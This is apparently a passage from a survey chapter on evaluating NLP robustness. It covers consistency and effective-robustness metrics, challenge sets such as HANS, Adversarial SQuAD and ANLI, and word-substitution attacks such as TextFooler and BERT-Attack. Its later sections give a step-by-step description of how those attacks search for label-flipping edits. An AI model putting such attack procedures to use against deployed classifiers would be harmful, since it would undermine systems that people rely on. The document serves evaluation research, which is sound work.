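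The "kept" share is the simplest case of consistency, which counts a set of related items only if the model gets every item right. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) measures consistency on sets built by making small edits to a test item that usually change its correct answer. BERT scored 93.8 on the original IMDb film reviews and 84.2 on the edited ones, with a consistency of 77.8. The formula gives a minimum of 78.0, but consistency can fall just below that here because the 93.8 comes from the full test set and the consistency from the 488 reviews that were edited.

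So BERT was about as inconsistent as those two scores allow, probably because the edits reversed each review's sentiment. A model that overlooks the edit and repeats its answer gets exactly one of the two versions right, which pushes consistency down to the minimum.

Consistency tends to rise with accuracy, so *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) proposes a correction called relative consistency. This is the probability that a model would get no more pairs fully right than it did if its correct answers were scattered at random over all the items. On 100 pairs, a model with 130 right answers and 45 fully right pairs has a relative consistency of 93.0%. Another with 150 right answers and 55 fully right pairs has 37.1%, although it is better on both raw counts.

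The calculation treats all items as equally hard, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge, so it suits models like A poorly. Model A has 135 right answers over 100 pairs, and scattering them at random gives about 45 pairs with both answers right, on average. Model A cannot have more than 42 such pairs, because it has only 42 perturbed items right, so it would look inconsistent even if it were perfectly consistent. A fairer baseline for such lopsided scores is the product of the two accuracies, 0.93 × 0.42, or about 39 pairs, which is what a model would get if its errors on the two versions were unrelated.

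### The worst of several variants

A test may contain several perturbed versions of each item, such as five different typos. Researchers can average over all of them, or count an item as right only if the model gets every version right:

worst-of-k accuracy = items right in all k variants / all items

The share of items a model gets right under every attack can't be higher than its accuracy under the most damaging one. Wang, Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT-base had 6.32% accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler, 30.37% under TextBugger and 13.78% under PWWS, all attacks that change words or characters. The mean is 16.8%, but the model got at most 6.32% of the items right under all three.

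Worst-of-k accuracy can only stay level or fall as k grows, so the score is hard to interpret without k. Accuracy under attack works the same way, with k set by how long the attack searches. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared a search-engine model with a version trained to resist attacks. The trained version looked much more robust when the attack searched for at most 128 steps, but its advantage was much smaller when the attack had up to 512 steps and more candidates at each step.

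### Effective robustness

Models with higher clean accuracy usually have higher robust accuracy too. Effective robustness is an attempt to remove that part of the score. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced it for image classifiers. They plotted the clean and robust accuracy of many models and fitted a line. A model's effective robustness is its vertical distance from that line:

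effective robustness = R − β(C)

Here β(C) is the robust accuracy that the line predicts for a model with clean accuracy C. The line is straight on a logit scale, which stretches the ends of the range near 0 and 100. With accuracies written as fractions, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it as

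logit(β(C)) = w × logit(C) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Suppose a group of comparison models gives w = 0.5 and b = −1.5. For model A, logit(0.93) is 2.59, so the right-hand side is −0.21 and the predicted robust accuracy is 44.9%. Model A's actual robust accuracy, 42%, is 2.9 points below the prediction. For model B, the prediction is 35.6% and the actual figure is 40%, which is 4.4 points above. By this measure, B is more robust.

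A different comparison group could reverse the result. With w = 0.05 and b = −0.5, the line is almost flat and predicts 40.8 for A and 39.9 for B, so A is 1.2 points above the line and B only 0.1. B ranks above A whenever the line predicts that robust accuracy rises by more than two points between clean scores of 86 and 93.

Robust accuracy sometimes stays nearly flat as clean accuracy rises. Taori and colleagues had to fit two separate lines to results on ImageNet-A, a collection of images that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the standard test all scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while the scores of more accurate models rose steeply with clean accuracy.

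Researchers also have to decide which models to use for comparison. Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models, excluding any trained for robustness or on much more data. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the method to SQuAD in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* and fitted the line to fully fine-tuned models. Those models therefore have an effective robustness of about zero on average, and every other kind of model is measured against them.

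Effective robustness also depends on the choice of clean test set. Shi and colleagues compared image models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC. Each group seemed to have more effective robustness when the clean test set came from the other group's dataset, because its clean score was lower there. Shi and colleagues instead predict robust accuracy from both clean scores at once. In one of their comparisons, this cut the average effective robustness of ImageNet models from 3.91 points to 0.56. The same problem would arise when comparing a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI with one fine-tuned on another inference dataset.

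High effective robustness can also come from making a model worse. If model B were a "hardened" version of model A, then by the first line above, the hardening would have moved the model from 2.9 points below the prediction to 4.4 above, although the model lost accuracy on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in robust accuracy that a training method brings. Here it is 40 − 42 = −2. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, they found that models trained against adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but robust accuracy fell by an average of 8.5 points for the ResNet-50 models among them.

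### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

Papers that introduce new encoders mostly report only clean accuracy. *UltraBERT* (2026) compares its model with earlier ones on GLUE, SQuAD 2.0, named-entity recognition, reward modelling and retrieval, but doesn't test on perturbed versions of GLUE or SQuAD. It copies many of the earlier models' GLUE scores from their original papers. Copying saves work, and a check on one of those models, Ettin, reproduced its published GLUE averages to within 0.2 points. But a copied average doesn't include the answers to individual items, so it can't be used to calculate the share of items a model gets right in both the clean and perturbed versions. Shtopko and colleagues also copy their baselines, and they fine-tune with a single random seed, so their results don't show how much scores vary between runs.

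Papers about attacks tend to do the opposite. The main inference table in *RL-ATTACK* (2026) has columns for accuracy after the attack, the number of queries to the model, the similarity between the original and altered text, and the percentage of words changed. BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell to 2.03, with a spread of 0.54, after an average of 13 queries. The table has no column for clean accuracy, which a reader would need to convert 2.03 into a success rate. The query count is still useful for comparing attacks, since some rivals pushed SNLI accuracy lower but needed 1,000 queries and changed the meaning more.

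Wang, Xiao and colleagues' table is one of the more complete. Each row gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, success rate and number of queries for each of three attacks. They ran the attacks on entire test sets, while many researchers use a small sample. The table leaves out the spread between runs and how many altered items still had the same correct answer.

Small samples can make a model look invulnerable. Gidatkar and colleagues report a 0% attack success rate for RoBERTa-base and describe the model as remarkably resilient. But the attack skipped 13 of the 20 items because the model already got them wrong, so only seven were attacked. An attack that works on a third of all items would still fail on all seven about 6% of the time.

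Other papers emphasize the derived figure over the scores behind it. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) evaluates its methods on three GLUE tasks by relative drop and puts the clean scores in an appendix, explaining that the methods barely change them. Turbal and colleagues print the relative change in a success rate, so GPT-2's 8.1-point rise on gender bias, from 39.7% to 47.8%, appears as 20.40. Sign conventions also differ between papers. Gardner and colleagues show a fall of 9.6 points as −9.6, while Gupta and colleagues show falls as positive numbers and gains as negative ones.

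Ming and colleagues define robust accuracy, drop and success rate separately and give 95% confidence intervals for their scores. They report clean scores, perturbed scores and drops in three different tables, so readers have to gather each model's results from all three.

### A minimal reporting table

The table below needs one column per model, and its values are invented. It leaves out the drop, relative drop and effective robustness because readers can calculate the first two from the table and fit their own line for the third. It includes the share of items answered correctly in both the clean and perturbed versions because readers can't calculate that from the two accuracy scores. In this example, the perturbation turned (93 − 38) / 93 = 59.1% of model A's correct answers wrong, compared with 61.6% of model B's, so model A does better on this measure even though its relative drop is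 larger.

| Entry | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test set and number of items | name, 1,000 | name, 1,000 |
| Data used to choose settings | separate development set | separate development set |
| Clean accuracy, mean and standard deviation of five runs | 93.0 ± 0.2 | 86.0 ± 0.3 |
| Second test, by name and version | typo set, version 1 | typo set, version 1 |
| Robust accuracy, mean and standard deviation of five runs | 42.0 ± 2.1 | 40.0 ± 1.8 |
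| Items right in both versions | 38.0 | 33.0 |
| Variants per item, or maximum queries for an attack | 1 | 1 |
| Altered items whose correct answer people confirmed | 192 of 200 checked | 192 of 200 checked |

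## Hand-built test sets that expose shortcuts

A shortcut that works on the training data usually works on the standard test set too, because both come from the same source. Clean accuracy therefore can't distinguish a model that uses the shortcut from one that has learned the task. To tell them apart, researchers build challenge sets, which are fixed test sets that test one skill or contain many items where a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer.

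One shortcut for inference is to answer "entailment" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted such pairs among MNLI's 392,702 training examples. The correct label was entailment for 2,158 of them and something else for 261, so the shortcut is right for 89% of these pairs. If the test set has the same mix, a model that gets every exception wrong loses about 0.07 points of MNLI accuracy and less than 0.01 points of its GLUE score. In 133 of the exceptions, the first sentence has a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get those right by adding a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" when a negation disappears, while still using the first.

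Gaps like this come partly from how people write the examples. In SNLI, the other large crowdsourced inference dataset, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment examples, in either the training or test set. Gardner and colleagues point out that collecting more test items in the same way would reproduce such biases.

### HANS

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests natural language inference (NLI) models for three related shortcuts, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics. A model using any of these heuristics predicts that a sentence entails certain other sentences made from its own words. The last two columns show the accuracy of BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, on pairs where the heuristic is right and on pairs where it is wrong.

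| Heuristic | What the first sentence supposedly entails | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong | BERT when right | BERT when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" / "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" / "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" | 99% | 4% |
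| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" / "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 98% | 16% |

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of the three heuristics, five where the heuristic works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. Half of the 30,000 pairs in HANS are labelled "entailment" and half "non-entailment", which covers both "neutral" and "contradiction". The templates use nouns and verbs that make sense together in either order, so a model can't reject a sentence just because it is implausible. Templates that depend on a verb's grammar use only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in the MNLI training data.

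BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS it averaged 97% on the entailment half and 12% on the non-entailment half, because it answered "entailment" almost every time. Its overall score was 55%, slightly better than guessing. It got 0% right when the subject and object changed places, as in the doctors and lawyer example. It did better with conditional clauses, getting about half right. For example, "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" doesn't entail "The doctor resigned".

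People also find HANS sentences harder than MNLI's, but that doesn't explain BERT's result. Three linguists who had not seen HANS before scored 97% on a sample, and 95 crowdworkers averaged 76%. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so they weren't using the heuristics HANS tests for.

McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data, because MNLI contains too few examples that show how grammar bears on inference. BERT probably already had the grammatical information it needed, since an earlier study had found that the same pretrained model was good at matching verbs to their subjects. In a follow-up, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, and BERT then got nearly everything in HANS right.

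Later results for ordinary fine-tuning vary, partly because HANS scores differ a lot between runs of the same recipe. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, found published BERT-base scores on HANS from 50.0% to 62.5%. When they fine-tuned BERT-base with two different training programs, the two models had similar MNLI accuracy (83.7% and 84.0%) but scored 54% and 69% on HANS.

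Larger models did better, but only above a certain size. In the same experiments, BERT versions with 4 to 42 million parameters stayed between 50% and 52%, while BERT-large reached 72% with one program and 78% with the other. Longer fine-tuning also helped. Bhargava and colleagues cite evidence that the few HANS-like pairs in MNLI take longer to learn, and that longer training makes no difference once those pairs are removed. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also reports that training for more than ten passes over the data significantly improves BERT-base on HANS.

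The 2019 finding still holds with the usual short fine-tuning. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report 52.4% accuracy on HANS for BERT, with 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the non-entailment pairs for the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports 59.0% for BERT-base before any correction for shortcuts. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses HANS to look for the same heuristics in a larger model, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B.

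### Adversarial SQuAD

A reading comprehension model can find many answers by looking for the part of the paragraph that shares the most words with the question. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested for this shortcut by adding a sentence to the paragraph that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. One SQuAD question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer is John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", a model that had answered correctly switched to Jeff Dean.

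Their main method, AddSent, builds the sentence in four steps. Take the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. The question becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list covering 26 types, in this case "Central Park".
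3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement, and three others discard versions that are ungrammatical or conflict with the correct answer.

AddSent then tries each surviving version at the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. AddOneSent picks one at random without running the model, so its test set is the same for every model.

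Jia and Liang tested 16 published models, all older than BERT, on 1,000 questions from the SQuAD development set. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 under AddSent and to 46.6 under AddOneSent. A higher SQuAD score did not guarantee a higher score on the altered paragraphs. An ensemble of BiDAF models scored 80.0 on the originals and 34.2 under AddSent, while a single Mnemonic Reader model scored 78.5 and 46.6.

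People scored 92.6 on the original questions, 89.2 under AddOneSent and 79.5 under AddSent. The AddSent score overstates the effect on people because it keeps the worst result from up to five versions, and anyone who answers the same question several times will occasionally make a mistake. Among answers that changed from correct to wrong, 96.6% of models' new answers came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% of people's.

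The models' successes also fit the word-matching explanation. The question shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph in 41.5% of cases where the BiDAF ensemble kept its correct answer, but in only 21.0% of cases where it changed to a wrong one.

BERT raised scores on AddSent and AddOneSent, but much of the gain seems to have come from better reading comprehension overall. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) compared several training methods on both sets. The BERT version with the best scores did well largely because it had a higher F1 on ordinary SQuAD. The gap between its clean and altered scores shrank only modestly. KAR, which uses word relations from the dictionary WordNet, had the smallest gap. Newer fine-tuned models do much better. In 2023, Gupta and colleagues reported a best F1 of 84.1 on AddSent and 85.0 on AddOneSent, about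 nine points below the same models' scores on the standard questions.

### PAWS, stress tests and ANLI

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applies the idea behind HANS to paraphrases. About 80% of the roughly 1,000 QQP question pairs that contain exactly the same words are paraphrases, so word overlap predicts the label well there. Zhang, Baldridge and He built pairs for which word overlap is a poor guide. A program swapped words of the same type within a sentence and used a language model to keep only fluent results, which gave pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" For sentences from Wikipedia, they also translated text into German and back to get true paraphrases with a different word order. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

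BERT-base, fine-tuned on QQP, scored 90.5% on the standard test set and 33.5% on PAWS-QQP, the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Only 31.3% of the pairs in PAWS-QQP are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would score about the same as BERT, and always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%.

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sorted a leading model's errors into types and wrote programs to generate tests for six of those types. Two of the tests measure reasoning about antonyms and numbers. Three add distracting text that leaves the correct label unchanged, for example by putting "and true is true" at the end of the second sentence. The sixth introduces spelling errors.

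Naik and colleagues tested models from before BERT. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) later ran BERT on the same tests after training it on several inference datasets, including one made of adversarial examples. BERT scored 86.0% on MNLI's matched development set, 61.6% on the same items with "and true is true" added, and 78.3% on the test with spelling errors.

The adversarial examples in that training came from ANLI. In each of ANLI's three rounds, writers tried to fool the current model, with a target label and a limited number of tries per passage. At least two other people had to confirm the correct label before an item could enter a test set. The first round targeted BERT-large, and the second and third targeted RoBERTa models that had also trained on items from the earlier rounds.

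BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI, scored 86.7% on MNLI but 0.0%, 28.9% and 28.8% on rounds 1, 2 and 3, where guessing gives 33%. It scored zero on round 1 because that test set contains only items this model got wrong. The choice of target model also affects comparisons. RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets, beat BERT by about four points on MNLI and scored 47.6% on round 1. On rounds 2 and 3, which contain the kinds of items RoBERTa gets wrong, it scored 25.4% and 22.1%, below BERT. Bowman and Dahl had this problem in mind when they objected to tests made of current models' errors.

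### CheckList and contrast sets

CheckList is a method for writing many small tests, modelled on software testing. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, list language capabilities that a task needs, such as handling negation or the order of events, and suggest three types of test for each:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and the same question with "before" are not duplicates.
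- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as swapping two neighbouring letters.
- A directional test makes a change that should affect it in a known way. Replacing a person's name in only one of two duplicate questions should make them non-duplicates.

BERT-base had 91.1% accuracy on QQP but failed 98.0% of the before-and-after cases, 35.1% of the name tests and 18.2% of the typo tests. A BERT-large with 93.2 F1 on SQuAD failed every case like "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor?" It also failed 9.8% of the time when Ribeiro and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to SQuAD paragraphs without trying to make it resemble the question.

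A single failure rate can hide a pattern here too. For texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", BERT-large wrongly named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. When the woman was not the doctor, it wrongly named her only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the bias reversed.

CheckList also makes failures easier to find. Eighteen people with experience in language processing each spent two hours testing BERT on QQP. Those without CheckList found an average of 2.2 serious problems, while those with its list of capabilities and template tools found 6.2.

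Contrast sets stay closer to the original data because they are made by small edits to it, which usually change the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators make these edits by hand. They advise against using a model to choose the edits, so that the set doesn't reflect one model's weaknesses. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so a person could make about 1,000 items in a week.

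BERT's 9.6-point drop on film reviews was one of the smaller ones. On DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting and arithmetic, a system built on BERT fell from 79.9 F1 to 54.2 and answered every question correctly in only 39.0% of the sets. Harder items don't explain the drop on the reviews, because people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

### Newer models on the same sets

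Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, including RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-2, OPT and T5, and tested them on many of these sets. For each set, they reported the best result among models that scored at least 85 on the standard test, so a typical model did worse than the figures below. The gap is the best model's standard score minus its challenge score.

| Challenge set | Best score | Gap |
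|---|---|---|
| Breaking NLI (words replaced with synonyms or antonyms) | 97.9 | −6.7 |
| Contrast set for film reviews, edited items | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| AddOneSent | 85.0 | 8.8 |
| AddSent | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| ANLI round 1 | 66.0 | 26.1 |
| ANLI round 2 | 53.5 | 38.6 |
| PAWS-QQP | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| ANLI round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 |

By 2023, fine-tuned models had largely solved the sentiment tests and Breaking NLI, but not PAWS-QQP or ANLI. The best PAWS-QQP score, 50.9%, is well above BERT's 33.5% but still below the about 69% that a program would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

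On HANS, the best model scored 98.9% on the lexical overlap part, but scores stayed near 70% on the other two. Gupta and colleagues also list 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be a mistake because the three parts are the same size and their best scores average only 80.1%. Training data matters as well as model size, since a T5 model they trained on WANLI, a more carefully built inference dataset, did not fail on any part of HANS.

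CheckList showed a larger gap between clean accuracy and basic skills. All 19 models scored above 89% on QQP, but they scored much lower on 53 CheckList tests for the same task, with accuracy as low as 51% for the smallest OPT model. No model scored above 95% on even 45% of the tests, and on seven tests no model scored above 60%. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement levelled off, and on several tests accuracy fell by ten points from one size to the next. The newer 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Tülu 2 did no better than the largest T5.

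Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B on contrast sets, prompting it with eight worked examples. The model had already been trained to follow instructions on most of these tasks. It scored much higher on the original items than on consistency, the share of sets it got entirely right. Its consistency was well above the 2020 results on film reviews and three of the reading tasks, but not on DROP or on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even though its standard scores had risen on almost every task. Asking it to explain its reasoning first did not help.

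### What a challenge set leaves open

These scores don't reflect how often the probed cases occur in real use. Suppose BERT gets 84% of ordinary inference pairs right and 12% of pairs like those in the non-entailment half of HANS. If 10% of an application's inputs are like the HANS pairs, BERT's accuracy there is 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 12 = 76.8%. If such pairs are as rare as in MNLI, its accuracy falls by only about 0.05 points. HANS has 15,000 of them because McCoy and colleagues generated that many, so the count doesn't show how common they are in the application. Estimating that would take a sample of the application's own inputs.

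A model that fails on a template may still handle natural sentences with the same feature. Ribeiro and colleagues' BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the SST-2 validation sentences containing a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the cases from a template that produces sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The template isolates one kind of negation, while the SST-2 sentences, which come from film reviews, often contain other clues to the answer. The published CheckList tables show only a selection of tests, each of which at least one model failed, so their failure rates can't be averaged into an overall score.

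A good score on a hand-built test set is weaker evidence than a bad one. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can show that a model has learned the wrong boundary between answers but can't confirm that it has learned the right one, because nobody can label every possible variation of an item. They note that the same is true of challenge sets and the original test set. A model can also score well by learning patterns specific to the test. When Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on sentences like AddSent's, its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. The retrained model scored only 39.2 when they used different fake answers and put the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph.

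Progress on HANS doesn't guarantee that a model has stopped favouring "entailment" elsewhere. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for four passes over the training data, the amount of training that had given an average of 69% on HANS. They then altered random letters in 30% of the content words in the MNLI examples the model had been least sure of. Its accuracy rose by 18 to 36 points on pairs whose correct label was entailment and fell by 10 to 29 points on contradictions, depending on the type of alteration. A model that relies on overlap should have chosen "entailment" less often, because the alterations left fewer matching words.

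## Attacks that search for a damaging change

A search-based attack tailors its altered items to each model, unlike a fixed challenge set. In the papers that introduced two well-known attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, BERT models with clean accuracy above 80% fell below 20% under attack on most of the datasets tested. Later researchers found that the attacks' changes had often altered the correct answer, and that BERT did far better when they limited the changes more strictly.

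### How a word-substitution attack works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) designed TextFooler, described in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, to work without access to a model's parameters. In each query, it sends the model a text and gets back the probability of each label.

1. **Rank the words.** The algorithm deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the prediction, it adds the rise in the probability of the new label. It then drops function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking.
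2. **Propose substitutes.** It takes the most important word and looks up its 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors that places synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
3. **Filter them.** It keeps substitutes that are the same part of speech and leave the text similar enough to what it was, according to a separate model that turns sentences into vectors.
4. **Try the rest.** If any substitute changes the prediction, the algorithm picks the one that keeps the text most similar and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

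A model classifies the review "A charming film, though the ending is clumsy" as positive with probability 0.90. The review and the probabilities here and below are invented.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.40 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |
| film | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| ending | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| clumsy | 0.97 | −0.07 |

The attack starts with "charming". Suppose three substitutes pass the filters: "delightful" gives 0.93, "lovely" 0.91 and "quaint" 0.55. None of them changes the prediction, so the attack keeps "quaint", the lowest-scoring, and moves on to "film". "Movie" gives 0.52 and "picture" gives 0.46, which makes the prediction negative. The result is "A quaint picture, though the ending is clumsy", after 14 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions and five for the substitutes. Most readers would still call the review positive,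 though less warm than before.

BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) follows the same loop but gets its substitutes from a pretrained BERT, which predicts words that would fit at each position. The attack leaves the original word visible while BERT predicts, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. Words that fit the same context can still have opposite meanings, so for sentiment tasks the attack also removes antonyms.

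### BERT's scores in the original papers

Li and colleagues ran both attacks on fine-tuned BERT models, using 1,000 test items per dataset. The AG News task is to identify the topic of a news item. The SNLI and MNLI figures are for attacks that changed only the second sentence.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack | Queries per item (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
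| Fake news detection | 97.8 | 19.3 | 15.5 | 4,403 / 1,558 |
| Yelp | 95.6 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 743 / 273 |
| AG News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 357 / 213 |
| IMDB | 90.9 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1,134 / 454 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 60 / 16 |
| MNLI, matched | 85.1 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 78 / 19 |

Most of the damage comes from choosing the right words to change. BERT's accuracy on AG News was 12.5% when Jin and colleagues replaced the most important words, but 80.8% when they replaced randomly chosen words at the same rate. On MR, a set of single sentences from film reviews, the figures were 11.5% and 68.3%. Accuracy under attack therefore measures how a model does on the worst changes an algorithm could find, and is a poor guide to how often an ordinary rewording would cause an error.

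### Whether the correct answer survives

All these scores assume that the original answer is still correct after the attack changes the text, but Jin and colleagues give an example where it is not. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat running, but "a girl is running" does not, because the kid could be a boy. A model that changes its answer to "neutral" is right, but the attack still counts as a success.

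Both teams checked their altered items with human judges. Jin and colleagues' judges gave the altered text the same label as the original in 92% of cases on MR and 85% on SNLI. Li and colleagues' annotators were 91% accurate on original IMDB reviews and 85% on altered ones. On MNLI, their accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. BERT lost about 77 points on MNLI under the same attack, so changed labels can't explain most of its drop, though the annotators' 20-point loss is too large to ignore.

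Tests on other models suggest that altering a long text is less likely to change its correct label. Jin and colleagues gave the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT to two older, weaker networks, which got 84.1% and 85.1% right, only about five points below their accuracy on the standard test. Most of the altered reviews must therefore still have contained enough evidence for the correct answer. On SNLI, where the second sentence averages eight words, two other networks got only 58.2% and 54.6% of the items altered to fool BERT right, compared with about 85% of the originals. Either the labels had changed more often or the models shared more weaknesses.

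Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, applied a stricter test, asking crowdworkers whether each word swap preserved the meaning of the text around it. On average, the workers at least somewhat agreed for only 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 7% of BERT-Attack's. A successful attack usually makes several swaps, so Hauser and colleagues estimated the chance that all of them are acceptable:

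P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × vⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and v is the share of single swaps that people accept. With v = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. Across the four attacks studied, an estimated 96% to 99% of successes did not preserve the meaning.

That figure doesn't mean that 96% of the labels were wrong. In one AG News item from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), an attack replaced "Congress" with "Senate", which changes the facts but probably not the news topic. A change in meaning matters more for inference than for topic classification.

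### Stricter limits on the changes

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, between "not sure" and "agree". Morris and colleagues argue that earlier studies got higher ratings because those studies asked whether two texts were similar, and people tend to call two long texts similar when only a few words differ.

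They then kept TextFooler's search method and tightened its limits. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between the old and new words' vectors from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and added a grammar checker. They based both thresholds on surveys of what people accepted. The table shows attack success rates against BERT and, where they collected them, meaning ratings.

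| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, stricter limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Meaning rating, original limits | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, stricter limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |

A BERT model with 86.0% clean accuracy on MR would keep about 77% accuracy under the stricter attack, instead of 11.5% under the original one. Most of this difference came from the word limit. Removing it raised the attack's success rate to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset, while removing the grammar checker raised it by less than two percentage points.

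One example shows the kind of change the stricter limits exclude. TextFooler changed "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable" to end in "just memorable", and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive. The new sentence is much closer to praise, so the new prediction is defensible. The stricter attack found no successful change to this sentence. It still found clear errors, such as a negative review beginning "Skip the film" that BERT classified as positive once "film" became "films".

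The limits on allowed changes also affected success rates far more than the search method did. On MR, Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the best ones. Under the original limits, TextFooler's search succeeded 91.1% of the time and the genetic algorithm 95.0%. Under stricter limits, the rates fell to 10.6% and 12.0%. The genetic algorithm needed more than 40 times as many queries.

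Hauser and colleagues found that a software detail had a similar effect. TextFooler compares each altered text with the previous version instead of the original, so the text can drift far from the original in small steps that each pass the check. When they compared every version with the original and kept the same numerical limits, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp.

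They also criticise Morris and colleagues' thresholds as too strict, because people accepted some swaps with lower similarity scores. The low success rates in the table may therefore understate how many valid damaging changes exist. Both attacks swap only single words, and Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would do against full paraphrases.

### A recount with surviving labels

Gupta and colleagues kept the same limits but counted an attack as successful only if the original label still applied and a detector missed the change. They ran five attacks on 19 models fine-tuned on MNLI and AG News. On MNLI, TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL, a generative model with 1.6 billion parameters, fell from 94.9% under the usual definition to 6%. The smallest drop on MNLI was 51.5 percentage points, for DeepWordBug, which misspells words instead of replacing them.

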